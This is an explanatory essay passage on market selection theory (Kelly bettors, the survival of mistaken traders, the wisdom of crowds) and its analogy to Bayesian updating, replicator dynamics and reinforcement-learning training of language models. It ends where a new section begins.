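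Now a second trader enters who wants 99.9% of everything there is to consume if the dividend is below 0.001, and a tiny fixed amount otherwise. The chance of such a low dividend is one in a million, and buying this plan takes only about 0.3% of total wealth. Yet the stock's price falls from half the price of a bond to a quarter of it. The first trader would now have almost nothing to consume in the worst case, and would therefore pay a great deal for a bond, which pays out even then, unlike the stock.

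The second trader's demand in this example is simply assumed. Kogan and colleagues go on to derive such demands from beliefs in their model of two traders who consume at the end. If both have logarithmic utility, their formula for the stock price can be written as

1 / price = accurate trader's share / accurate trader's price + mistaken trader's share / mistaken trader's price,

where each trader's price is what the stock would cost, in bonds, if that trader owned everything. Suppose the accurate trader's price is $1 and a pessimist's is 1 cent. A pessimist with only 1% of the wealth brings the price down to about 50 cents. An optimist with the same 1% who thinks the stock is worth $100 raises it by only about a cent.

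Traders disagree this much about a price only when the payoff is distant. Someone who underestimates annual growth by 2 percentage points would value a claim on output at a hundredth of its correct price only if the payoff were about 230 years away. The price of a ticket that pays $1 on the next coin flip is the average of traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, so a trader with 1% of the wealth can't move it by more than a cent.

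In *Market Selection*, where traders consume throughout, Kogan and colleagues find that bounded relative risk aversion guarantees that the accurate trader survives and that the mistaken trader's influence on the price of a dollar paid in a given outcome fades. In general, this influence depends on how much the mistaken trader's share of consumption fluctuates, and even a very small share can fluctuate enough to affect the price.

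When relative risk aversion grows without limit, a trader with wrong beliefs can keep both wealth and influence. Suppose total consumption grows by 2% per round, whichever way the coin lands, and that once traders are rich, each extra dollar lowers the value of the next one by the same percentage. The 50% trader's errors then cost them a fixed number of dollars per flip relative to the 60% trader. The gap in consumption grows steadily, but total consumption grows exponentially, so the gap becomes negligible relative to the total. Each trader ends up consuming about half, and the price of a heads ticket stays at about 55 cents forever.

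### Preferences that separate risk from time

In the standard models, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. That willingness is called the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, and in these models it equals 1 divided by relative risk aversion. Recursive preferences, which many economists use to explain asset prices, let the two vary independently.

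*Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) shows that under such preferences a mistaken trader and an accurate one can both survive, even in complete markets and with equal patience. When one trader is close to extinction, prices reflect the other's beliefs, so the nearly extinct trader thinks that many assets are badly mispriced and expects very high returns. If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1, people save more when they expect higher returns. This extra saving can keep the trader from extinction even if their bets are poor.

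The open economics project QuantEcon works through some numbers in a lecture on this model, QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*. Growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points per period, and an optimist who never learns overestimates average growth by half a percentage point. The elasticity is about 1.5. The outcome depends on the traders' common attitude to risk:

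| Relative risk aversion | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | One trader, decided by luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist |

At a relative risk aversion of 5, an optimist close to extinction recovers because their wealth grows about 0.8 percentage points per period faster than the accurate trader's. Holding more of the risky asset, which pays more on average, adds 0.50 points. The volatility of this large position subtracts about 0.23 points, and extra saving adds about 0.55.

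If the accurate trader is the one close to extinction, the optimist has pushed the risky asset's price so high that the asset earns less than bonds on average. The accurate trader bets against it and also gains about 0.8 points per period, so neither trader can drive the other to extinction.

When risk aversion is very low, a trader who falls behind usually loses even more because they make such large bets. An unlucky start can ruin the accurate trader this way too. When risk aversion is very high, the two traders hold similar portfolios, so errors cost little, but the optimist still collects more of the large reward for bearing risk.

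Both traders can survive only if relative risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Standard preferences make these two quantities equal, so earlier work missed this possibility. Under those preferences, more risk aversion makes a nearly extinct trader bet more sensibly but also makes them save less, and these effects cancel out. Borovička argues that many asset-pricing models use values for which both traders survive.

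### A population of rational and irrational traders

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, takes a more direct approach. The model divides traders into a relatively rational type and a type that follows emotions, trends or rules of thumb. Their shares change according to the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population: a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is the share of rational traders, then

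rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (payoff of rational traders − payoff of irrational traders).

Zhang assumes that each type's payoff rises with the share of the other type, minus a fixed cost. Rational traders profit from mispricing, so they do better when more of the others are around. Irrational traders benefit from rational ones, who make it easier to trade and keep prices closer to their proper level. In Zhang's numerical example, the payoffs are

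rational: 1 + 1 × (1 − x) − 0.4
irrational: 1 + 0.6 × x

where 0.4 is the extra cost of disciplined trading. The two are equal when x is 0.375, and the market moves to this mix from any starting point that includes both types. Making disciplined trading cheaper, as Zhang expects algorithms and AI to do, raises the rational share. But it eliminates the irrational traders only if disciplined trading becomes cheaper than theirs by at least 0.6. If each type instead harms the other, 0.375 becomes a tipping point, and whichever type starts on the right side of it takes over.

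Irrational traders persist in Zhang's model because of the payoffs it assumes. Zhang does not model how prices form, so the payoffs don't come from actual trades. When rational traders exploit mispricing, someone must lose, but in the model irrational traders do better as rational ones become more common. In the coin market, the 50% trader loses 0.020 per flip relative to the 60% trader whatever their shares are, so becoming rare doesn't help the 50% trader, who vanishes. Zhang's equations also make irrational traders vanish if the payoff difference is constant and favors the rational type.

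The assumption that traders must pay for accuracy is easier to defend. Blume and Easley describe a model by Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders survive.

### Errors that are outweighed and errors that are never tested

In some of these markets, traders lose money because of their errors but win for another reason. The patient 50% trader loses money on every flip, on average, and would take over even sooner with the correct belief. In others, the error doesn't affect wealth, so someone who is wrong about the gold coin would end up with the same wealth if they were right.

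The orchard combines the two. Nobody can bet against the optimists, so they lose no money by being wrong, and their error also makes them save more. Correcting the belief would make them poorer in the long run. Similarly, the 88% trader facing fixed even odds does well because the false belief leads to better bets than the truth would. Such a belief is useful because of the actions it leads to, and a different false belief that led to the same actions would be just as useful.

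In some of these cases, more opportunities to bet would help eliminate traders with wrong beliefs. If traders could bet on the gold coin, a wrong belief about it that had cost them nothing would start losing them money. With ten silver coins per round instead of one, no amount of patience could make up for the 50% trader's errors. But adding bets can't help in the case of recursive preferences, because the traders can already bet on everything. If relative risk aversion is 5 and the elasticity is above 1.2, an optimist survives however large their error, though a pessimist may not.

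## Can wrong traders produce an accurate market forecast?

A market price can be accurate even if every trader is wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This idea, the wisdom of crowds, goes back to Francis Galton in 1907. Dindo and Massari (2020) point out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that it conflicts with the market selection hypothesis. Averaging works only while traders disagree, so when selection leaves only the most accurate trader, the price loses any accuracy that came from balancing their errors.

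Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only two traders believe 40% and 70%. If the 40% trader owns a third of the wealth and the 70% trader owns the rest, a heads ticket costs 60 cents, which matches the true probability. But if both bet the full amount that Kelly's rule recommends, the price moves away from 60 cents, as it did with the traders who believed 50% and 70%. The price becomes inaccurate much sooner here because the relative entropy is 0.081 for the 40% belief and only 0.023 for the 70% belief. If the two start with equal wealth, the 40% trader falls to 1% of the total after about 79 flips at the average rate, and the price settles near 70 cents.

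### Smaller bets

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, either because the full amount makes their wealth too volatile or because they don't fully trust their own estimates. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that this amounts to giving some weight to the market's opinion. A trader who stakes a fraction c of the Kelly bet behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

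c × own belief + (1 − c) × price.

This can be a sensible way to learn from the price. If a trader's belief is based on 10 flips and the trader thinks the market price is based on 90, c should be 10%.

If both traders stake a tenth of the Kelly bet, whichever one becomes poor tends to recover, so neither takes over. When the 70% trader owns nearly all the wealth, heads tickets cost 70 cents, and the 40% trader bets like someone who believes 67%. Because 67% is closer to the truth than the price is, the logarithm of the 40% trader's wealth grows by about 0.012 per flip on average. When the 40% trader owns nearly all the wealth, the price is 40 cents, the 70% trader bets like someone who believes 43%, and the logarithm of the 70% trader's wealth grows by about 0.023 per flip on average.

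At a price of 60 cents, heads raises the price by a third of a cent and tails lowers it by half a cent. Heads comes up 60% of the time, so these changes cancel out on average. The price tends to fall when it is above 60 cents and rise when it is below. By a rough calculation, it typically differs from 60 cents by about 3 cents, which gives an average relative entropy of about 0.002, a tenth of the 70% trader's. If the traders stake only a hundredth of the Kelly bet, the typical difference is about 1 cent, but the price takes ten times as long to return to 60 cents after a disturbance.

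Both traders survive if they stake less than about 69% of the Kelly bet. If they stake more, then once the trader who believes 40% has almost no money left, that trader bets like someone who believes less than 49.4%. This is a worse forecast than 70%, so the trader keeps losing.

Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They simulated 100,000 rounds of betting on a coin with a 60% chance of heads, with one trader who believes the chance is 30% and another who believes it is 80%. With full Kelly bets, the 80% trader won all the money and the price went to 80 cents. With bets a hundredth as large, both traders survived and the price averaged 60 cents. When they added a trader who believes the chance is 50%, all three survived with very small bets. As the bets grew, the 30% trader lost everything first, and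 with full Kelly bets only the 50% trader remained. They prove the result for full Kelly betting, but only conjecture, based on the simulations, that the average price approaches the true probability as bets shrink.

They also prove that betting cautiously can't make the price accurate if both traders err in the same direction. The one closer to the truth ends up with all the money, however small the bets are. For example, if the true probability is below 70%, traders who believe 70% and 80% will bring the price to 70 cents.

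In Kets and colleagues' model, very risk-averse traders produce much the same results as traders who stake a small fraction of the Kelly bet. The theorem that attitudes to risk do not affect survival doesn't apply because these traders never consume anything, so caution improves their bets without reducing their saving.

Dindo and Massari let traders choose how much to consume and save, and assume that some of them mix their own belief with a market consensus. If at least two traders with opposite errors give the consensus enough weight, both survive, and the consensus becomes more accurate than the best trader would be alone. The more they rely on the consensus, the closer it gets to the truth. But they can't rely on it completely, because if everyone did, nothing would determine the consensus.

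### How far the market can fall behind its best trader

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a guarantee for markets in which everyone makes full Kelly bets. They measure a forecaster's loss on each flip by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and add this up over all flips. Then for every trader,

market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1 / trader's initial share of wealth).

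The bound follows from how each flip changes a trader's share of wealth. The flip multiplies that share by the probability the trader gave to the outcome, divided by the probability implied by the price. The trader's final share is therefore the initial share multiplied by e^(market's total loss − trader's total loss). No share can exceed 1, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary to make the market look bad.

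If two traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the better trader's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long they trade. With 100 equally wealthy traders, the limit is 4.6. But the market can still forecast badly if its best trader does. Over 1,000 flips, a trader who always says 70% loses about 23 more than someone who says 60%, and the full Kelly market's loss ends up within 0.69 of that trader's loss. Over 1,000 flips after it has settled, the market with bets a tenth as large loses only about 2 more than the 60% forecast.

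Smaller bets are a disadvantage when some trader is already close to the truth. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with beliefs scattered randomly between 0% and 100%, betting on a fair coin. With full Kelly bets, the price closely followed the observed frequency of heads, because wealth moved to the traders whose beliefs matched it. With bets a fifth as large, the price kept fluctuating. It behaved like an average that gives each flip 4% less weight than the one after it, so a flip 17 rounds ago counts about half as much as the latest one. Inaccurate traders still influenced the price, although their errors no longer had to balance anyone else's.

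### When correct traders lose but prices stay accurate

Selection can eliminate the traders who are right and still leave prices accurate. Massari proved this for an economy with a continuum of traders, each of whom owns an infinitely small share of the wealth.

An urn contains one ball marked heads and one marked tails. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same kind. One group of traders sees what is in the urn before every draw, so they always know the correct chance of heads. Each trader in the other group believes the chance of heads is fixed, and together they hold every belief between 0% and 100%. They are all wrong, because the chance changes after every draw. Yet the informed group vanishes if all traders have the same discount factor and the same relative risk aversion, below 1.

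The proportion of heads balls in the urn settles over time, but nobody can know in advance at what value. Suppose it settles at 60%. Traders who believed 60% from the start do better than the informed traders, whose early forecasts followed the changing contents of the urn. The 60% trader had the same advantage over the Bayesian learner in the coin market, but here the lucky traders begin with a tiny share of the wealth. With logarithmic utility, their advantage and their small starting share balance out, and both groups survive.

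Traders whose relative risk aversion is below 1 save more when they expect high returns, and the lucky traders expect high returns in the history that actually occurs. Their extra saving lets the uninformed group slowly overtake the informed one. If relative risk aversion is one half, the ratio of the informed group's consumption to the uninformed group's falls tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold.

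The price stays accurate because each new ball changes the proportion of heads in the urn less as the urn fills. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, 600 of them marked heads, adding another changes the chance of drawing heads by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The wealthiest traders are those whose fixed beliefs match the proportion of heads so far, so their beliefs are very close to the true chance of heads on the next draw.

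This result depends on the long-run frequency being random. If the coin always had a 60% chance of heads, traders who knew this would survive. The result also requires a continuum of beliefs, but something similar happens with a large finite number of them. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is one of 100 possible values, chosen at random. The informed traders learn the value by Bayes' rule, while each of the others always believes in a different value. With a relative risk aversion of one half, the informed group ends up consuming about a hundredth as much as the uninformed group.

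### Under-reacting to evidence

A single learner can also combine wrong beliefs into an accurate forecast. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about the 60% coin, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 70%. Bayes' rule will eventually put nearly all the weight on 70%, because that hypothesis is less wrong. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, compares this learner with one who changes the weights by less after each flip:

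new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × weight given by Bayes' rule,

where α is between 0 and 1. This is the same equation that moves wealth between traders who stake a fraction of the Kelly bet, with hypotheses in place of traders and α in place of c. With α at 0.1, the learner never settles on either hypothesis, and the forecast stays around 60%.

Massari lets two such learners trade in a complete market with equal discount factors. If they start with the same hypotheses and weights, the under-reacting trader survives whatever the outcomes. For example, with logarithmic utility, two equally weighted hypotheses and an α of 0.1, the ratio of the under-reacting trader's wealth to the Bayesian's never falls below 1/1,024 of its starting value. If a mixture of the hypotheses is more accurate than any one of them and α is small enough, the Bayesian vanishes. With this coin, the logarithm of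 the Bayesian's relative wealth eventually falls by about 0.02 per flip.

In the coin example, the Bayesian can do better by considering more hypotheses. A Bayesian who considers every chance from 0% to 100% will learn that the true chance is 60% and drive out the trader who under-reacts. But Massari argues that if one of the two original hypotheses is true, the Bayesian with more hypotheses learns more slowly and loses to the under-reacting trader. A Bayesian who is certain that one of the original hypotheses is true also has no reason to add more. And complicated forecasting models may not have natural intermediate versions to add. So the case for under-reaction is strongest when nobody can write down a set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

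*Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) tests how general this advantage is. It compares four traders who consider only two possible chances of heads for a coin, 30% and 80%. The first applies Bayes' rule to every flip, and the second under-reacts to new flips. The third averages the second trader's last ten forecasts, and the fourth applies Bayes' rule to only the latest flip. When the true chance is 60%, the trader who averages forecasts takes all the wealth, and the one who applies Bayes' rule to every flip loses out fastest.

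The results changed when the chance of heads depended on the previous flip. When it was 75% after heads and 15% after tails, the forgetful trader won all the money in fewer than 100 rounds. That trader's forecasts, about 66% after heads and 41% after tails, were far from perfect but moved in the right direction, while the other traders responded too slowly to each change. When the coin tended to alternate instead, the trader who averaged forecasts won again.

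Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that no general ranking of these rules exists when all the available models are wrong. They did find that a trader who applies Bayes' rule to the forecasts of all the other traders always survives. Unlike the ruined imitator, who copied whoever had recently done best, this trader gives everyone some weight based on their whole record. But the trader has to know how everyone else forms their forecasts.

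### Accurate forecasts from inaccurate parts

Bottazzi and colleagues note that the equation for under-reaction also appears in machine learning, as an algorithm called Soft-Bayes that combines the forecasts of several experts. The experts could be heuristics inside one learner. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If one heuristic gives heads a 40% chance and has a third of the influence, and another gives it 70% and has the rest, the learner will forecast 60%. It is perfectly calibrated on this coin, although neither heuristic is. Tests of its forecasts on this coin alone can't distinguish it from a learner that represents the correct chance internally.

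The difference could matter if the coin changed. If the chance of heads rose to 80%, this learner could never forecast more than 70% by reweighting its two heuristics.

In this example, concentrating quickly on one heuristic makes the forecast less accurate even if the coin stays the same, because the forecast moves from 60% to 70%. It also makes the learner slower to adapt if the coin changes. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% for 1,000 flips and then drops to 50%. By the time of the drop, a learner that follows Bayes' rule gives the 40% heuristic so little weight that it takes about 880 more flips for the two heuristics to have equal weight again. The forecast stays near 70% for most of that time. After that, it moves to 40%, which is also wrong. A learner with an α of 0.1 gets to within about a percentage point of 50%, on average, in roughly 300 flips. Reinforcement learning that narrows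 a model to a single way of behaving could cause similar problems if the behaviors it removes had been correcting one another's errors.

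## How far does training resemble a market?

The last example could replace traders with heuristics because the same rule for updating shares appears in economics, statistics, biology and machine learning. Training a language model follows that rule only partly, and the differences affect which heuristics training favors.

### One rule in several fields

For a population that reproduces in separate generations, the replicator equation is

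new share = old share × payoff / average payoff,

where a type's payoff is its average number of offspring. Bayes' rule has the same form. The share is then the probability of a hypothesis, and the payoff is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. The coin market follows the same rule, with the price as the average payoff.

Harper (2009) and Shalizi (2009) independently pointed out the match between biology and statistics, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* respectively. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation, because no new hypotheses appear during updating.

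Bayes' rule is narrower than the replicator equation because the probability a hypothesis gives to heads does not depend on rival hypotheses, whereas in biology a type's payoff may depend on how common the other types are. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, gives an example of a market where such dependence matters. In a coin version of the example, one trader believes heads has a 60% chance, the other believes tails does, and the true chance favors whichever outcome the richer trader thinks more likely. Wealth still follows the replicator equation, but an early lead tends to become permanent because it makes the leader's belief true.

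Computer scientists use a related rule, called multiplicative weights, to combine the forecasts of several experts:

new weight = old weight × e^(step size × payoff) / total,

where dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. If the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that an expert gave to what happened, and the step size is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the rule becomes Bayes' rule. With very small steps, the logarithm of a weight changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. This is the form of the replicator equation that Zhang used for rational and irrational traders, as *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) also notes. With larger steps the versions can behave very differently in the long run, according to *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024).

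### When a reward counts as evidence

Multiplicative weights work with any payoff, so we can ask when selection by reward amounts to learning about the world. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) answers a version of this question for games. Payoffs work as evidence if they equal the logarithms of probabilities in a set of forecasts once we add the same amount to every option's payoff for a given outcome.

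A binary reward for guessing the coin flip passes this test. A heuristic that always answers "heads" earns 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Subtracting 1.313 from both rewards and taking exponentials gives 73% and 27%, which add up to 100%. With a step size of 1, selection therefore treats "always answer heads" like the belief that heads has a 73% chance, and "always answer tails" like the belief that heads has a 27% chance. The 73% doesn't depend on the coin's actual chance of landing heads, and would be 88% with a step size of 2.

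If the grader adds 0.1 to any answer with a confident tone, a confident "heads" earns 1.1 when the coin lands heads and 0.1 when it lands tails, while a plain "heads" earns 1 or 0. No two forecasts could produce these payoffs, because a forecast that gives more probability to heads must give less to tails, and so can't score higher on both outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever one option never pays less than another and sometimes pays more. The confident tone will spread at the same rate however the coin lands, so its success is not evidence about the coin.

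### What next-word prediction selects

Next-word prediction uses the logarithmic score, the payoff that turns selection into Bayesian updating. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes ordinary supervised training as minimizing the relative entropy of the training data with respect to the model.

Even so, training does not simply apply Bayes' rule to a model's heuristics. Bayes' rule scores each heuristic separately, while the training program scores the model's final forecast. Suppose that forecast is a weighted average of two heuristics, one that gives heads a 40% chance and one that gives it 70%. Each weight depends on an adjustable number called a logit, and equals e^logit divided by the sum of these terms for all the heuristics. The program changes each logit in the direction that improves the score of the combined forecast.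 Differentiating the score gives

change in logit = step size × (weight after applying Bayes' rule − current weight).

The under-reacting learner from the last section moves its weights by a fraction of the same gap. A model that takes small steps therefore also settles near 60%, whereas Bayes' rule would settle on 70%. In this example, pretraining resembles a market in which traders bet a small fraction of the Kelly stake.

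### Different rewards for the same coin

A model with this training gives "heads" a 60% probability, so it answers "heads" 60% of the time. Under binary reward, it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per flip, while a model that always answers "heads" earns 0.60. The table compares three predictors under three rewards. For binary reward, each predictor guesses heads as often as its stated probability implies.

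| Average reward per flip | 100% heads | 60% heads | 50% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct guess, otherwise 0 | **0.60** | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Minus the squared error of the forecast | −0.40 | **−0.24** | −0.25 |
| Logarithm of the probability given to the outcome | minus infinity | **−0.673** | −0.693 |

Selection favors certainty in the first row and calibration in the other two. Shalizi notes that all but one of the main results about Bayes' rule would carry over to multiplicative weights with other measures of error, provided the average error settles down in the long run. Depending on the reward, selection can find the most frequent winner as readily as the best forecaster.

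Several popular algorithms for training language models belong in the first row. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, when rewards are binary, these algorithms increase a quantity that rises with the probability of a correct answer. For the coin, that probability is highest when the model always answers "heads".

### How reinforcement learning differs from the replicator equation

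Most of these algorithms use a policy gradient, which means that they change the model's parameters in the direction that most increases average reward. Take a model that chooses among fixed heuristics, with weights that again depend on logits. If heuristic i has weight wᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is the sum of every weight times its reward. A small increase in logit i raises wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers each other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. The effect on average reward is therefore

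wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)rᵢ − sum over the other heuristics j of wᵢwⱼrⱼ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward).

The replicator equation would change the logit by rᵢ minus the average reward, without the extra factor wᵢ. The factor appears because the program learns only from responses that the model produces. A trader with 1% of the wealth still bets on every flip, but a heuristic with a weight of 1% affects only 1% of the responses.

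This makes it hard for a rare heuristic to spread. Suppose a heuristic starts at 1% and earns more than its only rival. With the same step size, it takes about 12 times as long to reach 50% under policy gradient as under the replicator equation. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 73 times as long.

Policy gradient also favors heuristics that are already common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) that if several heuristics tie for the highest reward, those with larger initial weights keep growing relative to the others. Suppose two equally good heuristics start at 40% and 20%, and a third, which earns no reward, starts at 40%. Once the third has fallen to 1%, the replicator equation leaves the other two at 66% and 33%, but policy gradient leaves them at about 88% and 11%. If one of the two relies on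 an accurate belief and the other on a false one, but both give the same answers during training, the more common belief gains even if it is the false one.

The extra factor disappears if the algorithm measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its logits. This method, the natural gradient, gives exactly the replicator equation, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) applies it to neural networks. Such updates do not depend on how common an action already is, which *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper presenting a software library for research on games, describes as a practical benefit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The plain version differs from the replicator equation by a similar factor, but adding a relative entropy penalty makes the two match.

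### Evidence from trained models

Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled "A" and refuses to answer those labeled "B", while Bob does the opposite. At first, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on only the questions labeled "A", rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled "A" and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled "B", although the underlying questions were the same.

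The reward selected a whole character, including habits that did not help earn the reward. The researchers built the characters to be separate, so the experiment shows that training can work this way, but not how often it does.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a similar idea on a model with about 500 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers measured how common each behavior was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. They then predicted its spread with the formula

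rate of change of log-odds = constant × 2 × advantage in reward × share × (1 − share),

where log-odds means ln[share / (1 − share)]. The policy gradient formula above gives the same result for two heuristics. The developers fitted the constant on one run, and a related formula then predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the best of several attempts by the starting model, had a correlation of 0.46.

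The method also predicted whether changes to the reward would make an unwanted behavior spread or fade, and the developers used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. This is good evidence that selection describes part of what happens in a real training run. But a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, and the behaviors were visible features of the text, which are much easier to count than beliefs.

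### The pull of the starting policy

Developers often use the formula from the first section, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The smaller c is, the more the reward counts. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under this formula is

new probability = old probability × e^(reward / c) / total.

This policy is optimal because the quantity to maximize equals a constant minus the relative entropy of the model's policy with respect to it. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the old policy as the prior and e^(reward / c) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would occur even if the reward perfectly captured what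 people want.

Suppose a model answers "heads" 60% of the time, and a binary reward averages 0.6 for "heads" and 0.4 for "tails". With the penalty weight c at 1, the best policy answers "heads" about 65% of the time, and lowering c to 0.1 raises that to about 92%. The penalty limits the move toward certainty, but no value of c makes the well-calibrated starting policy the best one.

The penalty also limits how far selection can go. Suppose a 60% heuristic and a 50% heuristic start with equal weights, and the reward for using each is its average logarithmic score. With c at 0.01, the 60% heuristic ends with 88% of the weight, as it would under Bayes' rule after 100 typical flips. Further training brings the model closer to this mixture but never beyond it, whereas in the coin market the 50% trader's share keeps shrinking toward zero. A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy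 can therefore preserve inaccurate heuristics from pretraining.

These results describe the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that training with an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at the same distance from the starting policy. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain some experimental regularities, such as average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the relative entropy.

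### What selection costs

While a population is adapting, its less successful types hold back its growth. In a 1961 model by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, this lost growth is proportional to the information the population gains about its environment. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, found that Kimura's model did not fit their experiments with *E. coli* bacteria.

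McGee and colleagues replace Kimura's measure of lost growth with regret, a concept from the theory of learning algorithms. Regret here compares the growth of an evolving population with that of a population whose composition stays fixed through the same sequence of environments. They prove that the information gained can't exceed the regret, even if the environment changes arbitrarily or a type's success depends on which other types are present. Their experiments support this bound.

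The coin market illustrates this if we measure information by the relative entropy of the current wealth shares with respect to the starting ones. Suppose the 60% trader and the 50% trader start with equal wealth, and the 60% trader now has 90% of the total. The shares have gained about 0.37 nats of information, and the market's forecasts have scored about 0.59 worse in total than the 60% trader's. As the 50% trader's share approaches zero, both numbers approach ln 2, or about 0.69.

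McGee and colleagues also show that selection is asymptotically optimal for the problem populations face. Multiplicative weights have a similar guarantee. In continuous time with a step size of 1, their total regret is at most the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 13.8 for a million heuristics. The same bound limits how far a market of full Kelly bettors can fall behind its best trader.

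Ordinary policy gradient is less efficient than the replicator equation. When a better heuristic grows from 1% to 99% against a single rival, the total reward lost is about 4.6 units under the replicator equation and about 54 units under policy gradient with the same step size.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of correspondence between models: they may be identical under different names, a theorem may translate one into the other, or they may share a form that fails under some conditions. The table applies this distinction to training. Its first two columns match exactly only if the traders have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors.

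| Market | Bayes' rule | Training | How well training matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Hypothesis | Heuristic | Analogy, because heuristics share parameters |
| Share of wealth | Probability of the hypothesis | Weight of the heuristic | Analogy, because policy gradient adds a factor |
| Initial wealth | Prior probability | Starting policy | Theorem, for the best policy under a penalty |
| Probability given to the outcome | Likelihood | e^(reward / c) | Identity if the reward is the logarithmic score and c is 1 |
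| Price | Probability of the data | Average reward | Analogy, as the standard to beat |
| Size of bets | None | None | No match |
| Saving and patience | None | None | No match |

One trader's losses do not alter another trader's beliefs, but many heuristics in a neural network share parameters, so an update that strengthens one may strengthen, weaken or change others. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread, can describe some of these side effects.

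Training also changes the heuristics themselves, as mutation does in biology. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) stresses that the match with Bayes' rule holds only for selection without mutation in infinite populations. Mutation is largely random with respect to its effects, whereas a gradient points toward higher reward. Training could turn a heuristic that assigns an outcome 50% probability into one that assigns it 60%, which a market can't do if its traders never change their beliefs. But training could just as easily push a heuristic from 60% to certainty if the reward favors certainty.

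Heuristics also have no budgets. Several traders with wrong beliefs in earlier sections survived because of how much they chose to bet and save, but patience can't preserve an inaccurate heuristic in this way. The belief about the gold coin, on which nobody could bet, has a closer counterpart in training, because a heuristic can be wrong indefinitely about anything that never affects its reward.

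Finally, rewards in training add up, while wealth in a market multiplies. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine copies of an AI agent that all face the same choice between two actions. The first action succeeds in 80% of generations and the second in the rest. Copies that choose correctly reproduce, and the others disappear. A single copy has the best odds if it always chooses the first action, but if every copy does so, the line dies out the first time the second action succeeds. The line grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the first action and 20% the second, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

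Kuhle (2015) makes the same point in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* with two ferries, one sound and one leaking. All the rational passengers board the sound ferry, so if it happens to sink, none of them survive.

With the 60% coin, a line of agents under these rules grows fastest if 60% of its copies guess heads. Any other split reduces its growth rate by the relative entropy of the true odds with respect to that split. Under binary reward, guessing heads 60% of the time earned only 0.52, less than always guessing heads. It does better here because all the copies face the same flip and a wrong guess is fatal.

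In reinforcement learning with binary reward, a wrong guess about a coin flip gets no reward, and the rewards from other flips make up for it. A market bettor who is certain of heads and stakes everything on it is ruined at the first tails, but a heuristic that always answers "heads" can be wrong 40% of the time and still come to dominate the model's behavior.

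## What happens when a learner is built as an internal market?

Some learning programs give their heuristics budgets. These heuristics, which may be rules or small agents, bid for the right to act, pay one another, and are removed when they run out of money. Because these programs are designed as markets, they show more directly whether competition for wealth inside a learner produces accurate beliefs.

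### Rules that pay each other

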